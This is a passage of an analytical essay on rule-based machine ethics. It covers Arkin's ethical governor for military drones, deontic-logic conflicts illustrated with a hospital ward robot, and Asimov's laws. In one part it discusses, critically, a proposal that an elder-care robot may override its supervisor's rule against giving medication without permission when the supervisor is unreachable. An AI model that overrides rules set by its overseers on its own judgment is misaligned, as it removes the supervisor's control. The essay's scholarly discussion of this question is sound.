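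In this design, an obligation only permits the robot to use force. The governor never proposes an action, so an applicable obligation has no effect unless the control system proposes force. The U-turn rule had the opposite defect, because its author meant to give permission but wrote a command. Each new obligation widens the range of cases in which the robot may use force, so who writes the obligations matters a great deal.

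*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a proof of concept on ARI, a humanoid robot, in which obligations work as commands. Each obligation corresponds to a module that makes the robot do something, such as greet the user or display an exercise, and the enforcement software starts the module when the rule requires it. In the demonstration, the robot guided a user through an exercise and, under another clause of the same rule, asked whether the user wanted to rest, stop or continue. The demonstration tested only one representative rule, but it shows that a robot of this kind can act on an obligation that its planner has overlooked.

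The order of the governor's checks also means that a prohibition always overrides an obligation. If the ward robot used the same order in S3, it would suppress going to bed 1 before it reached W1, and would not detect the conflict. Under the governor, the only way to let a particular obligation prevail is to rewrite the prohibition's condition so that the prohibition no longer applies.

### Two simulated missions

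Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They set the control system to propose force against every enemy it identified, so the governor would have proposals to check.

In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where the mission allows attacks. The control system proposes to attack. The governor's program has recorded that the target is near a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies. The governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason.

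In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition forbids attacking the convoy itself, and the robot is obligated to engage enemy convoys, so the governor moves on to the third check. It rejects options that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects it, and options that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It then selects an option that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. In this check, the governor weighs harms against military value within the limits set by the prohibitions, so the robot can kill a civilian without breaking any rule.

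These demonstrations show that the design is feasible, but showing that it is reliable would take many trials with uncertain information. Arkin's group assumed that the system could identify targets accurately. They acknowledged that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to outperform people eventually. Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios supplied the relevant information in advance. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) found no experiments on how well robots with this architecture choose between several actions in difficult situations.

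The assumption about identification matters especially for the prohibitions. If the aircraft's sensors had missed the cemetery, the program would have had no record of a landmark. If it treated missing facts as false, it would have found that the prohibition did not apply, and the attack would have passed the first check. A missing fact has the opposite effect in the second check, where it keeps an obligation from applying and so blocks the use of force. A stricter first check would require positive evidence that no landmark was nearby.

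### Criticism and later versions

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points to the same weakness. It asks how anyone can ensure that a robot with a governor will correctly tell fighters from civilians where soldiers do not wear uniforms, which even people find very hard. Rules cannot solve this problem because they take the classification as given.

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls the whole idea "misleading and dangerous". The paper argues in part that the designer or operator of a war robot has a conflict of interest that does not arise with the steam engine governor to which the design is compared, and that this makes effective control impossible in the proposed design. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because a runaway engine could destroy the factory. An army wants to restrain its robots but also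 to win, and it writes the rules of engagement and can switch individual rules off. "Impossible" seems too strong, since armies do sometimes enforce rules against their own interests, but nothing in the four steps would prevent an army from abusing its control over the rules.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) argues that governors judge individual actions or short plans but not behaviour over a longer period, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour. The criticism is fair to the governor alone, but Arkin's group also built an "ethical adaptor" that keeps a running total. It increases a value called "guilt" when an attack does more harm than the system predicted, and withdraws more of the robot's weapons as the value rises. When guilt reaches its maximum, the robot may not use force again until humans have reviewed the mission, but it can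 still carry out tasks such as reconnaissance.

Other researchers have tried to prove that such systems follow their rules. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a proof that an agent controlling an autonomous vehicle never executes a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. The proof depends on what the agent knows, so an agent with false information about its surroundings could satisfy the theorem and still do something terrible.

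Arkin told Robohub that he intended the architecture to be general, and his group adapted it for healthcare as the "intervening" ethical governor. As Dennis and Fisher explain, people with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may misread them and treat them less well. The new governor monitors conversations between patient and caregiver for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and uses rules to select a remark or gesture. If no rule calls for an intervention, it does nothing. Unlike the military governor, it initiates actions itself, so it can fail by not intervening when it should.

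### Whether doing nothing is safe

Both versions of the governor do nothing when their rules do not support an action. This null action is easy to justify if rules only restrict what a machine does. Blackson (2019), in *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics*, observes that a machine that never acts never acts wrongly, so in one sense the problem of giving machines ethics is already solved. If the ward robot's only rules were W2 and W4, which forbid it to visit isolated beds and to call the nurse at night, it could always comply by staying at its station, but W3 rules that out whenever an alarm sounds.

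Blackson also describes a case in which a machine chooses inaction because no rule mentions it. A train is about to kill five people, and a machine designed to promote public safety is standing on a bridge above the track. It can stop the train only by throwing an innocent bystander off the bridge. Its goal is to respond to the danger, and its stored beliefs count both saving the five people and ignoring the danger as responses, so it can plan either to throw the bystander or to ignore the danger. A prohibition on killing innocent bystanders rules out the first plan, leaving only the second. The prohibition does not show that ignoring the danger is right, though many people would accept that outcome here. If there were a harmless way to stop the train, the machine would still have no rule against ignoring the danger, so it would need some other reason to prefer the rescue.

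People who treat inaction as a safe default usually argue that the robot can always do nothing, that doing nothing breaks no prohibition, and that it leaves people free to reconsider. The third reason is strong for lethal force, since a commander can still order an attack later but nobody can undo one. It also makes sense for the ward robot in S4, where a delay does little harm.

Arkin's group relied on the second part when they said that the null response guarantees a permissible outcome. But in standard deontic logic, if attacking a convoy is obligatory, not attacking it is forbidden, so the null response breaks a rule. The guarantee holds only if the governor's obligations permit attacks without requiring them. If a designer adds a duty to act, such as W1, replacing an action with the null response may break a rule.

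The assumption that stopping is safe is built into a recent governor for a robot arm. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a language model to judge from a written description whether a task is unsafe. The governor turns the model's probabilities into a risk score:

R = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − the higher of the two probabilities) + 0.2 × the variance of the probabilities

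If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task, and otherwise it moves to a predefined safe pose. There is no list of rules here, so whoever sets the threshold chooses between the permissive and the strict default. When the model favors neither answer, both probabilities are 0.5 and the variance is 0, which gives R = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A threshold above 0.4 lets the arm proceed in that case, and a threshold of 0.4 or lower stops it.

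The model was right about 73% of the time, but it classed about a third of the unsafe descriptions (419 of 1,285) as acceptable. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested the governor on simulated tasks and described it as a conservative safety filter. Moving to a safe pose may well be harmless when an arm has not yet picked anything up, but it could harm a patient the arm was supporting.

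That example also shows that "doing nothing" can mean different things. The ward robot might be taking linen to bed 2 when the alarm sounds at bed 1. It could stop in the corridor or continue to bed 2, and a designer might call either the null action. Neither breaks W3, which only forbids staying at the station, but both leave W1 unfulfilled. If the robot stops, it might also block staff running to the patient.

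Some designs compare inaction with the alternatives, like any other option. Dennis and Fisher describe the "consequence engines" that Alan Winfield and colleagues built at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The engine simulates the outcome of each candidate action, including where nearby people are likely to go. If someone is heading for danger, the simulation shows the harm that would follow if the robot did not intercept them, and the robot can abandon its own task to intervene. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses a similar case in which a governor ranks the options by Asimov's laws, the first of which also forbids allowing harm through inaction.

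This approach depends on which options the robot considers. In the 2024 case, a planner suggests points where the robot could intercept the person, and the governor only ranks them. The researchers verified the governor by giving it every possible combination of evaluations, which checked the ranking but not the planner. If the planner misses a possible rescue, the robot will leave the person in danger even if the governor works correctly. Winfield's first engine avoided this by dividing the space around the robot into a grid and testing every option, but a later version tested only a sample for practical reasons.

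A robot that treats every preventable harm as a reason to act also risks interfering too much. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. They suggest the robot should check whether the owner knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke undisturbed.

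## Several obligatory actions, and actions both obligatory and forbidden

In S2, W1 makes going to each bed obligatory, and no rule forbids either trip. But because the robot can make only one trip at a time, each trip is also forbidden.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the derivation in general form. Let a stand for going to bed 1 and b for going to bed 2:

1. O(a), by W1.
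2. O(b), by W1.
3. The robot cannot do both, so necessarily, if it does b, it does not do a.
4. If b is obligatory, so is whatever b necessarily involves.
5. Therefore O(¬a), which means that going to bed 1 is forbidden.

Swapping the letters gives O(¬b) in the same way. Going to bed 1 is then both obligatory and forbidden, which axiom D rules out. In the encyclopedia, "necessarily" means physical necessity, because no law of logic prevents a robot from being in two places. Step 4 in standard deontic logic allows only logical necessity, so the derivation there must assume the one-action limit as a fixed truth.

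### Three ways to read two alarms

If two alarms sound at once, most people would tell the robot to go to one of the beds, and few would call the situation a contradiction. On this first reading, the robot's only obligation is O(a ∨ b), to go to bed 1 or bed 2, and either trip fulfils it completely. *Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) defends this analysis for all insoluble conflicts between obligations of equal weight. The analysis is easy to accept in ordinary cases. For example, if two people are drowning and a bystander can save only one, hardly anyone thinks he does wrong by saving one rather than the other.

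Under this reading S2 is a tie, meaning that any one of the favoured actions satisfies the rules. In a conflict, the robot leaves some rule unsatisfied whatever it does. The difference depends on whether the patient who has to wait has a particular claim on the robot's help. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) holds that choosing among equally needy people is not a genuine dilemma if none of them has such a claim. W1 as written appears to give each patient one, since it requires the robot to go to any bed whose alarm sounds. If the hospital has told patients that the robot will come when they ring, S2 is a conflict. If it has said only that the robot will always be attending to someone who rang, S2 is a tie, and the designer should rewrite W1 to match.

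On the second reading, the robot goes to one bed after the other. This removes the contradiction at step 3, because the robot can go to bed 1 by one time and to bed 2 by another. Suppose the robot needs one minute to reach either bed from its station, three minutes to help a patient, and one minute to cross between beds. It then reaches the first patient after one minute and the second after five. If W1 allows five minutes, the robot can meet both obligations in either order. If W1 allows only two minutes, the obligations conflict again. If it allows two minutes for bed 2 and six for bed 1, the robot can comply only by going to bed 2 first.

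Delay is also part of the standard reply to one of the oldest examples of a moral conflict. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates denies that one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. Withholding the weapon is more important, and the borrower can return it when the friend has recovered. Delay does not help in S3, because W2 forbids going to bed 1 for as long as it is isolated. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), make the same distinction for people, who can avoid some conflicts by planning better or promising less, but not those that come from incompatible obligations.

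On the third reading, each "obligatory" is provisional, a prima facie obligation that must still be weighed against the others. This suits cases in which different rules conflict and one may be more important. In S2, both labels come from W1, and a rule cannot override itself. Philosophers' best-known example of such symmetry comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Treating the labels as provisional in a symmetrical case only postpones the question. Unless some further fact distinguishes the two beds, the verdict has to be "either one" or "both", and doing both is impossible.

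### What every best action guarantees

John Horty's logic, which Bringsjord and colleagues used for their intensive-care robots, builds the first reading into its definition of "ought". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, apply it to self-driving cars. The definition has four parts:

- Every possible future has a numerical value.
- An action is the set of futures that remain possible once the agent has taken it.
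- One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
- The agent ought to see to it that A if and only if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose that in S2 a nurse has already set off for one of the beds, but the robot does not know which. Let the value of an outcome be the number of patients who have someone with them. Calling the nurse would add no value here, so the table omits it.

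| | Nurse goes to bed 1 | Nurse goes to bed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to bed 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot goes to bed 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Robot stays at the station | 1 | 1 |

Going to bed 1 dominates staying, because it is never worse and is better if the nurse goes to bed 2. Going to bed 2 dominates staying for the corresponding reason. Neither trip dominates the other, so both are optimal. Both guarantee that the robot goes to one of the beds, so it ought to go to one of them. But neither specific trip is obligatory, because the other is also optimal and does not guarantee it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the same effect with a diagram in which an agent has two optimal actions that guarantee nothing in common, and so has no obligations at that moment.

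Optimal actions need not be equally good. In each case in the table, one trip is better than the other, but the robot lacks the information to tell which. Horty's logic also has a conditional ought, which excludes the futures where the condition fails. Given that the nurse is going to bed 1, only the trip to bed 2 is optimal, so it becomes obligatory. A robot that can see which way the nurse has turned therefore doesn't have to choose between two optimal trips.

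This ought can never produce a conflict, because at least one action is optimal if the number of actions is finite, and no single action can guarantee both A and ¬A. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses the same operator and derives weak permission from it in the usual way, so the ward robot is permitted to go to bed 1 and is also permitted to go to bed 2. Step 1 of the two-step procedure finds no single obligatory action, and step 2 returns the two trips because staying is forbidden.

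The drawback is that obligations no longer come from rules like W1 but from the values, which someone at the hospital has to supply. This is easy for S2, where counting patients is enough. In S3, someone would have to weigh an unattended patient against a possible infection, and the result would determine the robot's action without W1 or W2.

### Breaking a tie

If S2 is a tie, the robot still has to choose a bed. The rules do not forbid a random choice, which needs no further data and favours neither bed over many alarms. Robots usually choose their next movement many times a second, so one that made a new random choice each time would keep turning round in the corridor. It should choose once and keep to that choice until it arrives or the labels change.

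Alternatively, the designer can add a secondary criterion, such as the nearest bed or the earliest alarm. Even if the criterion applies only to actions that the rules rank equally, it can have unintended effects. If bed 1 is nearer to the station, a nearest-bed criterion makes the patient in bed 2 wait every time both alarms sound. The earliest alarm is fairer in this respect, but it ignores how ill the patients are. If the staff think that the sicker patient should come first, they do not regard the beds as tied, and W1 should include the patient's condition.

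### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

In S3 the robot has only one alarm to answer, but W1 requires it to go to bed 1 and W2 forbids it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a conflict between two actions or states φ and ψ as follows, where ◇ means "it is possible that":

Conflict(φ, ψ) if and only if O(φ) ∧ O(ψ) ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

S2 fits this definition if the two obligations to visit a bed both hold. S3 is the special case in which ψ is ¬φ, so fulfilling both obligations is logically impossible, no matter how fast the robot can travel.

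The solution that worked for S2 does not help here. Requiring the robot to satisfy one rule or the other would give the obligation O(a ∨ ¬a), to go to bed 1 or not to go. Every action fulfils this obligation, including calling the nurse and fetching linen from bed 2.

The robot also cannot avoid breaking a rule by doing nothing. Hamblin, in *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, uses "quandary" for a situation in which everything someone could do, including nothing, breaks a rule. His example is a parking lot where one sign tells drivers to leave their keys in the dashboard and another tells them to remove the ignition key. A driver can avoid that quandary by parking elsewhere, but the ward robot cannot avoid S3, because W1 applies as soon as the alarm sounds, whatever the robot had planned.

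In standard deontic logic, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, which logicians call "deontic explosion". Wright sets out the proof in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, and the table below applies it to S3. Here p stands for "the robot goes to bed 1", and q can be any sentence, such as "the robot opens the medicine cabinet".

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(p) | W1 |
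| 2 | O(¬p) | W2 |
| 3 | O(p ∧ ¬p) | combining obligations: if two things are obligatory, doing both is obligatory |
| 4 | (p ∧ ¬p) → q | classical logic: a contradiction implies anything |
| 5 | O(p ∧ ¬p) → O(q) | closure under consequence, applied to step 4 |
| 6 | O(q) | modus ponens, from steps 3 and 5 |

Since q was arbitrary, the same proof also makes it obligatory to leave the cabinet shut. Peterson (2020), in *How to Act?*, considers this problem especially serious for artificial agents, because obligations often clash, and a machine that reasoned this way could then justify any action. In his example, a self-driving car arrives at a red light after an accident. The red light requires it to stop, its route goes straight on, a police officer signals it to turn right, and a pedestrian the officer has not noticed is standing in the way.

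### What the robot loses with each repair

Blocking the proof requires giving up one of the principles it uses, each of which is useful elsewhere in the robot's reasoning. Researchers have also discussed abandoning axiom D and the principle that "ought" implies "can", though the proof uses neither.

| Principle given up | Does this stop the explosion in S3? | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden (D) | no | the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" |
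| "Ought" implies "can" | no | a reason to drop duties it cannot carry out |
| Combining obligations | yes | conclusions that need two obligations at once |
| Closure under consequence | yes | duties to do what its other duties involve |
| A contradiction implies anything | yes | some ordinary reasoning by elimination |

**No contradictory obligations.** Dropping D does not prevent the explosion, even though D is the principle that forbids conflicts, because the proof above does not use it. Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other under D and are consistent without it, but the explosion follows either way. Without D, a robot that must prove every action permissible before taking it, as Bringsjord and colleagues require, could no longer do so even for its plainest duty. Although the philosopher E. J. Lemmon believed in real dilemmas, he remarked that a deontic logic without this principle contains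 only truisms and paradoxes.

The principle that **"ought" implies "can"** is a premise of a second argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If a and b are both obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. Whatever is obligatory is possible, so doing both must be possible, but doing both is impossible. Giving up the principle removes this contradiction in S2, but the robot still has a duty to visit both beds at once, which it will certainly fail to fulfil. Giving it up doesn't help in S3, because the proof of explosion doesn't use it.

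The principle that "ought" implies "can" is useful when something outside the rules prevents an action. If a locked door keeps the robot from bed 1, the principle cancels its duty to go there and frees it for other work. This is not always an advantage, because the robot may then go back to fetching linen, when the duty would have given it a reason to call the nurse.

Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected the principle of combining obligations because they believed that obligations can really conflict. They held that someone may be obliged to do each of two things without being obliged to do the impossible combination. Without the principle, the robot in S3 would have two separate obligations, and step 3 would fail.

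However, sound arguments often depend on the principle too. In Wright's example, Smith ought either to fight in the war or to perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. He evidently ought to perform alternative service, but that conclusion depends on taking the two obligations together. Likewise, if the ward robot must either go to bed 1 or call the nurse, and must not go to bed 1, it should conclude that it must call the nurse.

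Logicians have therefore looked for a restricted version. As Matchett, in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, recounts, Mathieu Beirlaen agrees with Williams about the problem but finds his remedy too crude, and proposes a modified rule for combining obligations. Another restriction, which Wright describes, allows a robot to combine two obligations only if it is logically possible to fulfil both. Wright reports that this avoids the explosion, but it does not do so by itself if closure under consequence remains in full force:

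1. Going to bed 1 is obligatory, so by closure, going to bed 1 or opening the cabinet is obligatory.
2. Not going to bed 1 is obligatory.
3. These two obligations are compatible, since the robot could open the cabinet and not go to bed 1. They therefore combine.
4. Together they imply opening the cabinet, so by closure, opening the cabinet is obligatory.

The last three steps have the same form as the argument about Smith. That argument is acceptable because the choice between fighting and alternative service was a duty in its own right, whereas the robot's choice between bed 1 and the cabinet is only a weaker obligation derived from W1. A test for logical possibility does not distinguish the two cases. Wright also describes a stricter test, which combines two obligations only if doing both is permitted. This test blocks the robot argument because W1 implies by closure that the robot must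 go to bed 1 or leave the cabinet shut. Opening the cabinet without going to bed 1 is therefore forbidden, and step 3 fails.

Without closure under consequence, a duty to go to bed 1 would not include a duty to open the door of the room, even if there were no other way in. The planner might still have the robot open the door, but the robot could not explain the action as something its rules required. Wright also discusses applying closure only to obligations that are permitted. The duty to open the door would then still follow in S1, but not in S3, where going to bed 1 is forbidden.

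Closure also produces unwelcome duties. In Ross's paradox, it turns a duty to mail a letter into a duty to mail it or burn it. A related principle, which makes the necessary means to a duty obligatory, leads to worse results. In *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, Hansen considers a person who must support his aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody. Under this principle, the robbery is obligatory. Scheutz and Malle derive a conflict for a robot in the same way. The robot must not harm anyone, and it must follow a person's orders. If that person orders an action that inevitably causes harm, closure turns the order into an obligation to cause harm. Weakening closure would reduce such conflicts, but the robot might then carry out the order without recognizing that it involves harm.

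**A contradiction implies anything.** Some logicians keep all the principles about obligation and reject this principle of the underlying logic instead. In their paraconsistent systems, a sentence can be both true and false without making every other sentence true. Most of these systems also don't allow "a" to be inferred from "f or a" and "not f", so the conclusion about Smith doesn't follow in them either. Peterson's own approach is to leave out the one inference rule, in a general framework for logics, that lets a contradiction imply everything.

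Peterson acknowledges that this achieves little. His logic prevents a robot in S3 from concluding that it should open the cabinet, but it does not determine whether the robot should go to bed 1. Someone outside the system has to decide. The same is true of every repair in the table. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead work out which norms the agent can obey together in each situation, and use priorities and numerical weights to decide which norms it should suspend.

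In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, Van Berkel and Straßer (2025) observe that most formal systems do not model how different types of conflict interact. Their calculus represents conflicts as arguments that attack one another, and covers dilemmas together with exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise from a violation. The ward needs something similar, because going to bed 1 in S3 also makes W5 apply.

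### Whether obligations can really conflict

All these repairs assume that a logic should allow conflicts. Immanuel Kant thought that conflicts between obligations were impossible. He argued that an obligation expresses the practical necessity of an action, and that two opposed actions cannot both be necessary, so "a collision of duties and obligations is not even conceivable". As *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* explains, Kant did accept that the grounds of ethical obligations can conflict. On this view, W1 and W2 each give the robot in S3 a ground for acting, but at most one of those grounds yields an obligation.

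Wright says Kant's claim "seems false" as a description of actual law, but defends it in a modified form. For example, a state might require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid them to stop in front of military bases, and a local agency might then put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant as demanding that those who enact and enforce laws remove such contradictions. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* takes the same position, and adds that nobody can rightfully enforce either of the conflicting duties until the contradiction is removed. The proper response is to revise one of the obligations rather than choose one to violate.

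This is also Wright's objection to the weakened logics, which let a program reason around a contradiction that should force somebody to make a decision. In Wright's example, one statute requires a court to punish intentional killers, another forbids it to punish minors, and the defendant is a minor who has killed intentionally. The court can't keep both obligations, so it has to qualify one of the statutes or say which prevails.

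Wright proposes a program that first lists every set of conclusions that is consistent and as complete as the facts and rules allow. In S3 there would be two such sets, one in which the robot must go to bed 1 and one in which it must not. A "skeptical" program accepts only what all the sets have in common, which here leaves the question open. Wright prefers a "credulous" program, which must select exactly one set. In Horty's later work, according to a review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of his two methods counts something as an ought if at least one set supports it. Both conclusions would then stand, and the conflict would remain.

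The robot can act once it selects one set, but the selection must also be justifiable by reference to laws, orders or judgments, and in S3 the robot has none to refer to. It discovers the conflict only after the alarm has started sounding. Wright's demand is therefore most useful before the hospital switches the robot on, when the staff have time to find the conflicts and change the rules.

Ruth Marcus took the opposite view from Kant. Her example, which Greenspan (1983) discusses, is close to S2. A doctor has two patients who need him equally, and he ought to save each of them but cannot save both. Marcus held that the doctor really has both obligations, and is not just uncertain about which patient has the stronger claim.

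Marcus also denied that such cases show a moral code to be inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The ward rules are consistent by that standard, because the robot could always obey all five in a hospital where alarms never overlapped and never sounded at an isolated bed.

Consistency in Marcus's sense is therefore too weak a requirement for testing a robot's rules. The ward's rulebook meets it, because the rules can all be obeyed together in at least one situation. Each bed's alarm may be sounding or silent, each bed may be isolated or not, and it may be day or night, which makes 32 combinations. Leaving W5 aside, the robot cannot obey all the applicable rules in 16 of them, or in 10 if the hospital treats two alarms as a tie, so that answering one is enough. These figures don't measure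 how often each combination occurs, but they show why a designer has to check the situations one at a time.

Williams and Marcus also appealed to what people feel afterwards. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. He would appropriately feel guilty whichever he chose. If guilt is appropriate only when one has done wrong, he would have done wrong either way. Opponents reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. The appropriate feeling may be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes and still be right to operate.

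An argument from guilt does not obviously apply to a ward robot, but its practical side, making amends, does. W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person he disappointed, even though he did nothing wrong. Similarly, a robot that goes to bed 1 in S2 has good reason to tell somebody that the patient in bed 2 is waiting, and the designer can require this without deciding whether the robot has violated W1.

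### The elder-care robot

Scheutz and Malle describe a robot that must face this problem alone while looking after a largely immobile person at home. It must keep the person's pain as low as possible, and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help find a more comfortable position, but the person asks for a painkiller instead. The robot tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor and fails, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. It knows that the painkiller is appropriate and has no medical side effects.

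In symbols, the robot has two rules and two facts:

1. If it has no permission, then O(¬administer).
2. If the person is in pain, then O(administer).
3. It has no permission.
4. The person is in pain.

Lines 1 and 3 forbid the robot from giving the painkiller, and lines 2 and 4 oblige it to do so. The case has the same structure as S3, except that one of the conflicting rules depends on a permission that the robot could normally get.

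Scheutz and Malle suggest that the principle that "ought" implies "can" might resolve the conflict. The robot cannot reach the supervisor, so it cannot obtain permission, and its obligation to obtain permission lapses. They then allow the robot to drop the first rule as well, give the painkiller, and later use this reasoning to justify itself to the supervisor.

The second part of this argument is doubtful. The principle cancels duties that the robot cannot carry out, but the first rule only requires it not to give medication without permission. Even when it cannot ask for permission, it can always comply by leaving the painkiller in the cupboard. If a failed call did cancel the prohibition, a broken wireless connection would allow the robot to give any drug in the house without permission. The conclusion seems acceptable in this case because the painkiller is harmless, but that fact is not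 in the four lines.

On Kant's view, as Wright develops it, the robot has two grounds for action, and whoever wrote its rules left a contradiction in them. The writer could remove the conflict by adding that the robot may give a harmless painkiller when it cannot reach the supervisor, or that it must always wait. Either change would help the next version of the robot, but not the person who is in pain now. Scheutz and Malle expect robots to keep meeting situations that their designers did not foresee. They point out that when both doing something and not doing it would harm somebody, an order to do either is enough to create a dilemma.

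Marcus's view fits the robot's situation that morning better. Both obligations stand, the robot will fail to meet one of them, and it should be able to explain the failure afterwards. But her view doesn't settle which obligation the robot should fulfil. Scheutz and Malle suggest that a human carer would consider how severe the pain is, and perhaps also whether she could later justify to the supervisor that she broke the rule. They leave open whether such dilemmas are "genuine" in the philosophers' sense and use "dilemma" for any apparent conflict between moral requirements.

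They also describe the first changes they made to a robot control system called DIARC, to let it deal with forbidden actions. DIARC carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Each script can now come with a list of impermissible actions, and the component that runs the scripts, the Action Manager, treats each action as follows:

1. It checks whether the action is on the list. If not, the action can go ahead.
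2. If the action is on the list, it searches for a permissible alternative, if necessary by asking the planner for a new plan.
3. If it finds none, it consults a moral reasoner, provided the robot has one, about whether to override the prohibition, for instance because not acting would be morally worse.
4. If the reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.

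In the elder-care case, the procedure would find the painkiller on the list and look for another way to relieve the pain. Changing the person's position might count, although the person has just asked for medication instead. If the search failed, the result would depend on the moral reasoner. A robot without one would abandon the script and leave the person in pain. Like Arkin's governor, this design therefore favours the prohibition unless something intervenes.

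When the Action Manager overrides a prohibition, it records what it did but leaves the action on the list of impermissible actions, whereas Wright would want someone to change the list. The design is closer to Marcus's view than to Kant's in this respect, because giving the painkiller remains forbidden even when the robot gives it.

A second change lets the designer list impermissible states as well as impermissible actions. The designer can then forbid a state such as a patient being dehydrated without foreseeing every action that might lead to it. The robot has to work out whether a goal implies any of the listed states, a kind of reasoning that closure under consequence supports. Scheutz and Malle warn that this reasoning may never finish if the goal implies none of the listed states, and that it is unclear how best to limit it. They present both changes as first steps and do not specify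 how the moral reasoner should judge whether breaking a rule would be better than obeying it.

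## Ranking the rules and allowing exceptions

Scheutz and Malle let their robot override a prohibition when its moral reasoner recommends doing so, but they leave open how the reasoner should decide. A designer can settle part of this in advance with a priority relation, which specifies the rule that prevails when two conflict. In S3, the robot would go to the isolated bed if the hospital ranked W1 above W2, and would keep away if the ranking were reversed.

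### A strict order

The best-known ranking of rules for robots comes from a short story. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, gave his fictional robots three laws, which in brief are:

1. A robot must not injure a human, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

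Bringsjord and colleagues use these laws as their example of a simple ethical code, but they warn that nobody can just give a robot the English sentences and tell it to follow them.

Asimov wrote the ranking into the Second and Third Laws as "unless" clauses. A designer could instead write three plain rules and add a separate statement that the First outranks the Second and the Second outranks the Third. The robot would behave the same way, but the designer could change the ranking without rewriting the rules.

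A strict ranking works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares two actions on the highest law, and if only one obeys it, the robot prefers that action. It looks at the next law only if the actions are equal on the one above. This settles many cases. Under Asimov's laws, a robot refuses a command to hit someone, and it obeys a command to walk into a fire if no human is at risk. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, points out that the Second Law even seems to require a robot to dismantle itself on request. In a late novel, Asimov imagined that a court would generally have to approve a robot's destruction, a safeguard the three laws do not contain.

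Under a strict order, one higher rule outweighs any number of lower ones. Suppose the hospital ranks its rules W2, W1, W3, W4, from highest to lowest. In S5, going to bed 1 breaks only W2, while calling the nurse breaks both W1 and W4. The robot calls the nurse, and would still do so if the call broke twenty more rules ranked below W2. The hospital wants this if W2 prevents a harm that nothing else could make up for. If W2 is only slightly more important than W1, the strict order exaggerates the difference.

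A strict ranking can also mean that the lower rules almost never affect what the robot does. Clarke notes that in Asimov's stories a robot often cannot act without some risk to a human. If every risk counted as a breach of the First Law, and a larger risk as a worse breach, the robot would always take the safest action, and human orders would matter only when two actions were equally safe. So the robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable, and the ranking doesn't set a threshold.

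### Conflicts inside one law

Ranking the laws does not help when the conflict is within a single law. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot called Robbie snatches a child away from an oncoming tractor and knocks the breath out of her. The First Law forbids both injuring her and leaving her in its path. Clarke describes Robbie as judging that a moment's breathlessness was the lesser harm. That judgment is sensible, but the three laws include no rule for making it.

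If two people are drowning and the robot can reach only one, the First Law still requires it to rescue both. This is the same problem as S2, where W1 sends the robot to two beds. The Second Law has the same weakness, because two people may give inconsistent orders. Clarke also imagines a man who threatens to kill himself unless the robot harms somebody else, so that the First Law counts against both obeying and refusing.

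An obvious fix is to rank the people as well. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot tells a human that it must put that person's safety before anyone else's. In another, robots agree to obey whoever's mind, character and knowledge make them fit to give orders. One of the robots then concludes that its companion robot is a human being, and fitter than the others. A real program could make the same mistake, because a ranking by some property applies to anything that has the property. If the hospital wants the ward robot to visit the sicker patient first in S2, it has to define both "sicker" and "patient".

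### Laws of varying strength

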